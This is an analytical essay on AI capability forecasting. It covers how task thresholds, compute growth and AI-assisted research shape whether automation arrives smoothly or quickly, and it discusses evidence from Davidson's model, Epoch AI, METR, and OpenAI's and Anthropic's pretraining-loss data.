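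People also need to know where a threshold is before they can direct effort towards it. The telegraph companies knew they had to reach the other side of the Atlantic. AI developers know that a reliable office worker would be valuable, but they don't know which missing skill is holding their systems back or how much work it will take to add it. They could put years of work into the wrong skill before discovering that the right one needs little.

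### What about abilities that matter on their own?

Some abilities could transform a field or cause a disaster without most of the others. An AI that could reliably break into banks' computers would be dangerous even if it couldn't drive, cook or write a decent novel. The effective number of tasks may therefore be much smaller than the number on any list.

A smooth average is little help in predicting when a particular ability will appear, as Ganguli and colleagues' results for early language models showed. The wide spread of thresholds that makes the average smooth also makes each ability's arrival harder to predict. With a threshold spread of two units and progress of one unit a year, a task picked at random has an 80% chance of becoming feasible within a particular 5.1-year period. With a spread of 0.2 units, that period is only six months. The average rises abruptly with the narrower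 spread, but it is a much better guide to when any one ability will appear.

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) argues that weak links can delay AI's benefits while bringing its risks forward. A long chain of tasks produces value only if every task succeeds, but an attacker needs to disrupt only one. Jones gives the example of someone using an AI with superhuman programming skill to hack the financial system or a virology lab.

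A ten-task job requires all ten tasks, but serious harm may require only one dangerous ability. Suppose any one of ten abilities would be enough to cause serious harm, and their thresholds are independent and distributed like those of ordinary tasks. When AI can do a share p of all tasks, the chance that it has at least one of the ten abilities is 1 − (1 − p)^10. That chance is 40% when AI can do 5% of tasks and 89% when it can do 20%, although at 20% it could do almost no ten-task jobs alone.

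Dangerous tasks may be harder for AI than ordinary ones, which would delay its ability to do them. Most attacks also involve several steps, and failure at one can stop the whole attack. Someone who wants to release a virus has to design it, obtain materials and do laboratory work. But here too, people can do the steps that AI can't, and a trained biologist may lack only one of the necessary skills. AI therefore becomes dangerous at a lower capability level when an expert uses it than when a beginner does. A test of whether AI can carry out the whole attack by itself would miss this difference. Testers can look for it by measuring each step separately and by checking how much AI helps people who can already do the other steps.

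## Does a smooth rise in capability mean a slow one?

How long testers have to run such checks depends on the calendar, and averaging over many tasks only smooths the curve against capability. Anyone who wants to know when AI will reach a given share of tasks also needs to know how fast capability is rising:

tasks gained per year = (tasks per unit of capability) × (units of capability gained per year).

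The time AI takes to go from doing few tasks to doing most therefore scales roughly with the spread of the thresholds divided by the pace of capability. With a spread of two units and progress of one unit a year, going from 10% to 90% of tasks took 5.1 years. It would take about six months if capability rose ten times as fast or the thresholds were ten times closer together.

The pace may also change during the climb. If capability starts out rising at one unit a year and that rate doubles every year, the same climb takes 2.2 years. AI takes about 18 months to get from 10% of tasks to half, and under nine months to get from half to 90%.

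Averaging doesn't soften a jump in capability either, as the earlier table of threshold spreads showed.

### How long would AI take to go from 20% to 100% of tasks?

Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, estimates how much AI must improve to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to automate all of them, and how long that will take. The report weights each task by its economic value in 2020. It counts a task as automatable only if automating it would be profitable and organisations could make the necessary changes within a year.

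Davidson measures capability by *effective compute*, the amount of computation in the largest training run, adjusted for the quality of the algorithms. If a better algorithm gets the same result from half the computation, effective compute doubles. It is the product of three things:

effective compute = quality of algorithms × computation per dollar × dollars spent.

Davidson's best guess is that, with 2020 algorithms, developers would need 10^32 calculations to train an AI that can do 20% of the tasks and 10^36 to train one that can do them all. The gap is a factor of 10,000, or four orders of magnitude. If the thresholds follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and 99% counts as nearly all, the gap covers about 3.2 standard deviations. The threshold spread (one standard deviation) is then about 1.3 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 18.

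There is little evidence for the size of the gap. GPT-3 used about 300 times as much training computation as GPT-2, and Davidson guesses that two more improvements of that size might cross the gap, which would make it about five orders of magnitude. A comparison with brains gives about two orders of magnitude. People with brains 10% bigger score about five IQ points higher, and Davidson extrapolates "heroically" from this to a brain ten times the size. But that comparison treats intelligence as a single quantity, so it doesn't account for the possibility that AI is far better at some tasks than at others, which would spread the thresholds out. Davidson considers anything from one to eight orders of magnitude plausible.

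Davidson expects effective compute to grow by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year once investors see how valuable AI is, while companies devote a growing share of the world's chips to their largest training run. He expects growth to slow to about 0.4 after that, because the share can't keep rising. At an average of 0.5, crossing four orders of magnitude takes eight years. A more careful simulation of human investment gives 12 years.

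Both figures leave out any help from AI itself. When Davidson adds AI that automates part of AI research, chip design and the wider economy, the 12 years shrink to about five.

The speed-up formula from the previous section gives a rough idea of why. If AI does a share f of the research in almost no time, research goes 1/(1 − f) times as fast, and each part of the gap takes only 1 − f times as long to cross. With thresholds spread evenly across the gap, 1 − f averages 0.4 as f rises from 20% to 100%, so 12 years become 4.8. AI would spend 3.6 of those years getting from 20% to 60% of tasks and only 1.2 getting through the rest. (The close match with the simulation is partly luck. The simulation also includes diminishing returns to research, limited computing power for experiments, and AI workers who outnumber the people they replace.)

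Davidson ran the simulation many times with different assumptions, then adjusted the results by judgement. The table shows the chance that the move from 20% to 100% takes less than a given number of years.

| Chance of taking less time than this | Simulation | Davidson's own estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 years | 0.3 years |
| 20% | 1.2 years | 0.8 years |
| 50% | 2.9 years | 3 years |
| 80% | 7.6 years | 10 years |
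| 90% | 12.5 years | 20 years |

In Davidson's simulation, even though capability never jumps, there is about a 15% chance that AI goes from doing a fifth of cognitive work to doing all of it in under a year. Davidson's own estimate, which allows for jumps, is roughly 25%. In most of these fast cases, either the gap between the two levels is small and companies can cross much of it by using more chips for one training run, or AI is already doing much of the research when the period begins.

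### What has changed since 2023?

The results depend heavily on how much computation full automation needs. Davidson's median of 10^36 calculations implied full automation around 2043. With a median of about 10^31, Davidson put the chance of a move that takes under a year at about 40%. A lower requirement limits how large the gap can be, and companies would meet that requirement while they could still greatly increase the share of chips used in their largest training run.

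Davidson (2026) returns to the feedback loop in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* Some algorithms hardly help small systems but help large ones a great deal. Past gains from such algorithms came partly from the growth of training runs, so AI researchers with a fixed amount of computing power might improve algorithms more slowly than the historical record suggests. Davidson accepts this but concludes that it probably matters little, given how often AI companies seem to measure their progress. That conclusion rests on a guess about the companies' methods, and Davidson asks them to publish the data that would settle the question.

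Davidson's gap also ends at a definite point, when AI can do everything. The economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh considered an alternative in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). They rank tasks by complexity and suppose that machines take over increasingly complex ones. If task complexity has a maximum, machines eventually do all the work and wages collapse. But wages can keep rising if the tail of ever more complex tasks is long enough that people always have something left to do.

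The shape of the tail changes the timing as well as the ending. Suppose AI can do 20% of tasks, and compare evenly spread thresholds that end after four orders of magnitude with a long tail in which each order of magnitude halves the share of tasks left:

| Orders of magnitude gained | Tasks done, thresholds evenly spread | Tasks done, long tail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 40% | 60% |
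| 2 | 60% | 80% |
| 3 | 80% | 90% |
| 4 | 100% | 95% |

With the long tail, AI masters most tasks sooner but never masters all of them. A fast early rise in capability is therefore weak evidence that full automation is close.

### Is AI already speeding up its own progress?

To see whether the pace has changed, researchers need a measure that covers both old and new models, which few single benchmarks do. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks, uses the basic formula

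expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. D plays the part of a task threshold, since a model with C equal to D should score 50%. Epoch AI fits all these numbers together to a large table of results. This makes it possible to compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models link their tests. Only differences between scores mean anything, and the scale puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

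Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for a change of pace in this index and three other measures: METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data and checked how well each predicted later results.

Progress sped up on all the measures except WeirdML. Two separate straight lines fitted best, one for ordinary models and one for *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models began with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as ordinary models. But several other accelerating curves fitted nearly as well, so the size of the speed-up is uncertain.

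That jump is a mild exception to the premise that the underlying capability does not jump. It may also be narrower than it looks, because the measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and train models on the results. WeirdML allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, and developers have not concentrated on that kind of work. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change of pace would be hard to detect.

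A later speed-up at Anthropic bears more directly on Davidson's feedback loop. METR investigated the company from the inside and found that its models' capability had risen about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before, on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. METR attributed most of the continuing speed-up to AI doing AI research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what this implies for the researchers themselves:

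1. Capability depends on computing power as well as algorithms. If computing power grows at its usual rate, algorithms must improve two to three times as fast for capability to rise twice as fast.
2. Better algorithms need experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally, and the computing power for experiments doesn't speed up, labour must become four to nine times as productive.
3. Good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so the current figure may be about ten.

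Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold gain, which is close, although people are poor judges of their own productivity. Cotra writes that if the gains keep compounding, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

Outsiders cannot check the most important step because METR's published report omits its reasons for crediting AI. In a late-2026 post on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist offers another explanation, arguing that the apparent industry-wide speed-up of 2024 was a speed-up in OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their trend steepened by a similar factor of about two. Each company may have had a one-time gain from large-scale training of reasoning models, Anthropic a year after OpenAI.

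A one-off gain of this kind leaves progress steady at a faster pace and halves the time AI needs to cross any remaining range of thresholds, whereas a feedback loop would keep shortening that time. One doubling of pace at each company fits either explanation, so a second doubling at Anthropic without a new training method would be much better evidence for the loop.

### Why did OpenAI's loss start falling faster?

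In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated for METR that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February, about seven times as fast. The factor ranges from four to ten depending on how METR fits the trend. If developers had only kept enlarging their models at a constant percentage rate, the power law would have made the loss fall by less each year.

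Loss barely improved for a long time before the change. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss as GPT-4, which was almost three years older. The fall in loss began with GPT-5.3.

That long pause suggests a less dramatic explanation than a sudden speedup in research. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, and that the results of two years of ordinary research arrived together once it solved the problem. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the model it finished around March 2026 in much the same way. After solving the problem, the company could enlarge its training runs quickly because it had gained a lot of computing power in the meantime.

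A backlog like this can produce a sevenfold speedup by itself. Suppose research would have lowered the loss by one unit a year, but a problem held back two of the four units due from the start of 2022 to the end of 2025. The measured pace over those four years is half a unit a year. If the two missing units arrive over the next nine months along with the usual progress, the pace in those months is 3.7 units a year, about seven times as fast. The research itself has not sped up, and the loss should soon return to falling by one unit a year.

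Anthropic's figures give this explanation some support. Its loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. METR thinks the difference may be partly because Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was nearly flat, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). A company without a backlog would have less to catch up on. But AI-assisted research would also produce some acceleration at both companies, and the data cover less than a year.

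The philosopher Toby Ord has raised the possibility that the change is also partly a measurement error, and OpenAI admits that its sample is small. Recent models train on more code than older ones, so their loss on code might fall faster than their loss on other text. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, measured the loss of publicly available models on code, web pages and other writing, and found that the choice of text made little difference to the relation between loss and capability. However, OpenAI's models could differ.

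A backlog of unreleased progress can make capability rise quickly for users even if research never sped up. If, after a delay, developers release two years of progress in a few months, their models pass two years' worth of task thresholds in those months, which for users is close to a jump.

### Why didn't capability scores speed up too?

Capability scores did not start rising faster when OpenAI's loss fell, on either the Epoch index or METR's own index, which METR used in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). If the fall in loss had translated directly into capability, the scores should have sped up at the same time.

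Part of the answer is that loss only measures the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December and stressed that reinforcement learning comes afterwards and doesn't affect the measure. A Japanese news summary, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), gives some of Kaplan's examples, with capability on Anthropic's version of the index:

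| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with practically the same loss. As Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes, much of that gain came from reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points less. At Anthropic, three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had similar losses and scored 130, 133 and 140. (Each company measures loss on its own code, so the levels can't be compared between companies.)

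Ivanov estimated how much AI progress came from something other than lower loss. In 19 publicly available reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, the Epoch score rose by 6.9 points a year among models with the same loss. The best publicly available reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year. So about half of the progress (range 35% to 75%) did not come from lower loss. It is unknown whether this holds for the leading companies' private models.

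These findings explain how capability can rise while loss hardly falls, as happened at OpenAI until early 2026. They don't explain why capability didn't rise faster when loss finally fell. METR's researchers suggested an answer in a short note on 5 December, as Techkoll reports. Models also differ in how well they use the extra text they write while working on a problem. Both indexes let models write a lot, so a model can score better by using that text well. OpenAI's progress may have come mainly from this skill in some years and from pretraining in others.

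For example, suppose a capability index rises by 16 points a year, with 14 points from better use of output and two from lower loss. If the contribution from lower loss then grows sevenfold to 14 points, and the contribution from better use of output shrinks to two, the index still rises by 16. This is the averaging argument applied to sources of progress instead of tasks. The rise stays steady only if one source slows as the other speeds up. That could happen if a company moves people and computing power from one to the other, but it would be a coincidence for the two changes to cancel exactly. METR's note presents the idea as a hypothesis and has had less review than METR's reports.

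The smoothing is also fragile because progress has only two main sources, pretraining and reinforcement learning. If both went well in the same year, capability could rise much faster than the index has so far.

### Does "smooth" depend on the scale?

Loss and the Epoch index give different pictures of 2026, and neither is the true scale of capability. Nobody knows whether a rise from 130 to 140 on the index is as large an improvement as a rise from 140 to 150, whereas a degree Celsius is the same amount of warming at any temperature. The two rises count as equal because the index is based on the assumption that scores on every benchmark follow the same S-shaped curve, differing only in position and steepness. A different curve might fit the scores about as well and space the models differently.

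METR's time horizon has a real unit, minutes of human work, but the same difficulty arises in choosing how to plot it. METR estimated a horizon of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for its successor, Opus 4.6. That increase was larger in minutes than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5, but it was only 1.3 doublings, compared with 12.5 to get from three seconds to 293 minutes.

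The choice also affects how large a jump looks in years of past progress, the measure AI Impacts uses. If the horizon had been doubling every four months, a jump of 1.3 doublings would equal about five months of progress. But at that rate the horizon would have grown by only 256 minutes in the previous year, so the same jump, measured in minutes, would be 426 minutes, or 20 months of progress.

The choice of benchmarks can also distort the measured rate of progress. Researchers design new tests to separate the best models of the day, and many of the tests that appeared around 2024 involve mathematics, coding and long chains of reasoning. If these tests separate reasoning models more sharply than older tests separated older models, steady progress can look like acceleration. Epoch AI's formula corrects for sharper tests, but only if its assumed curve is right. METR's task set has a similar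 change, since its very short tasks come from a different collection than its longer ones. Both measures show a speed-up in 2024, but their agreement may therefore be weaker evidence than agreement between two independent measures.

Stretching the scale doesn't change the dates on which AI masters each task, so researchers can avoid the problem by fixing a list of tasks in advance and measuring how long AI takes to go from mastering 10% of them to 90%. That time depends on which tasks are on the list, which is why the office tasks in the MIT survey suggest about a decade and the famous problems in mathematics suggest about eight months.
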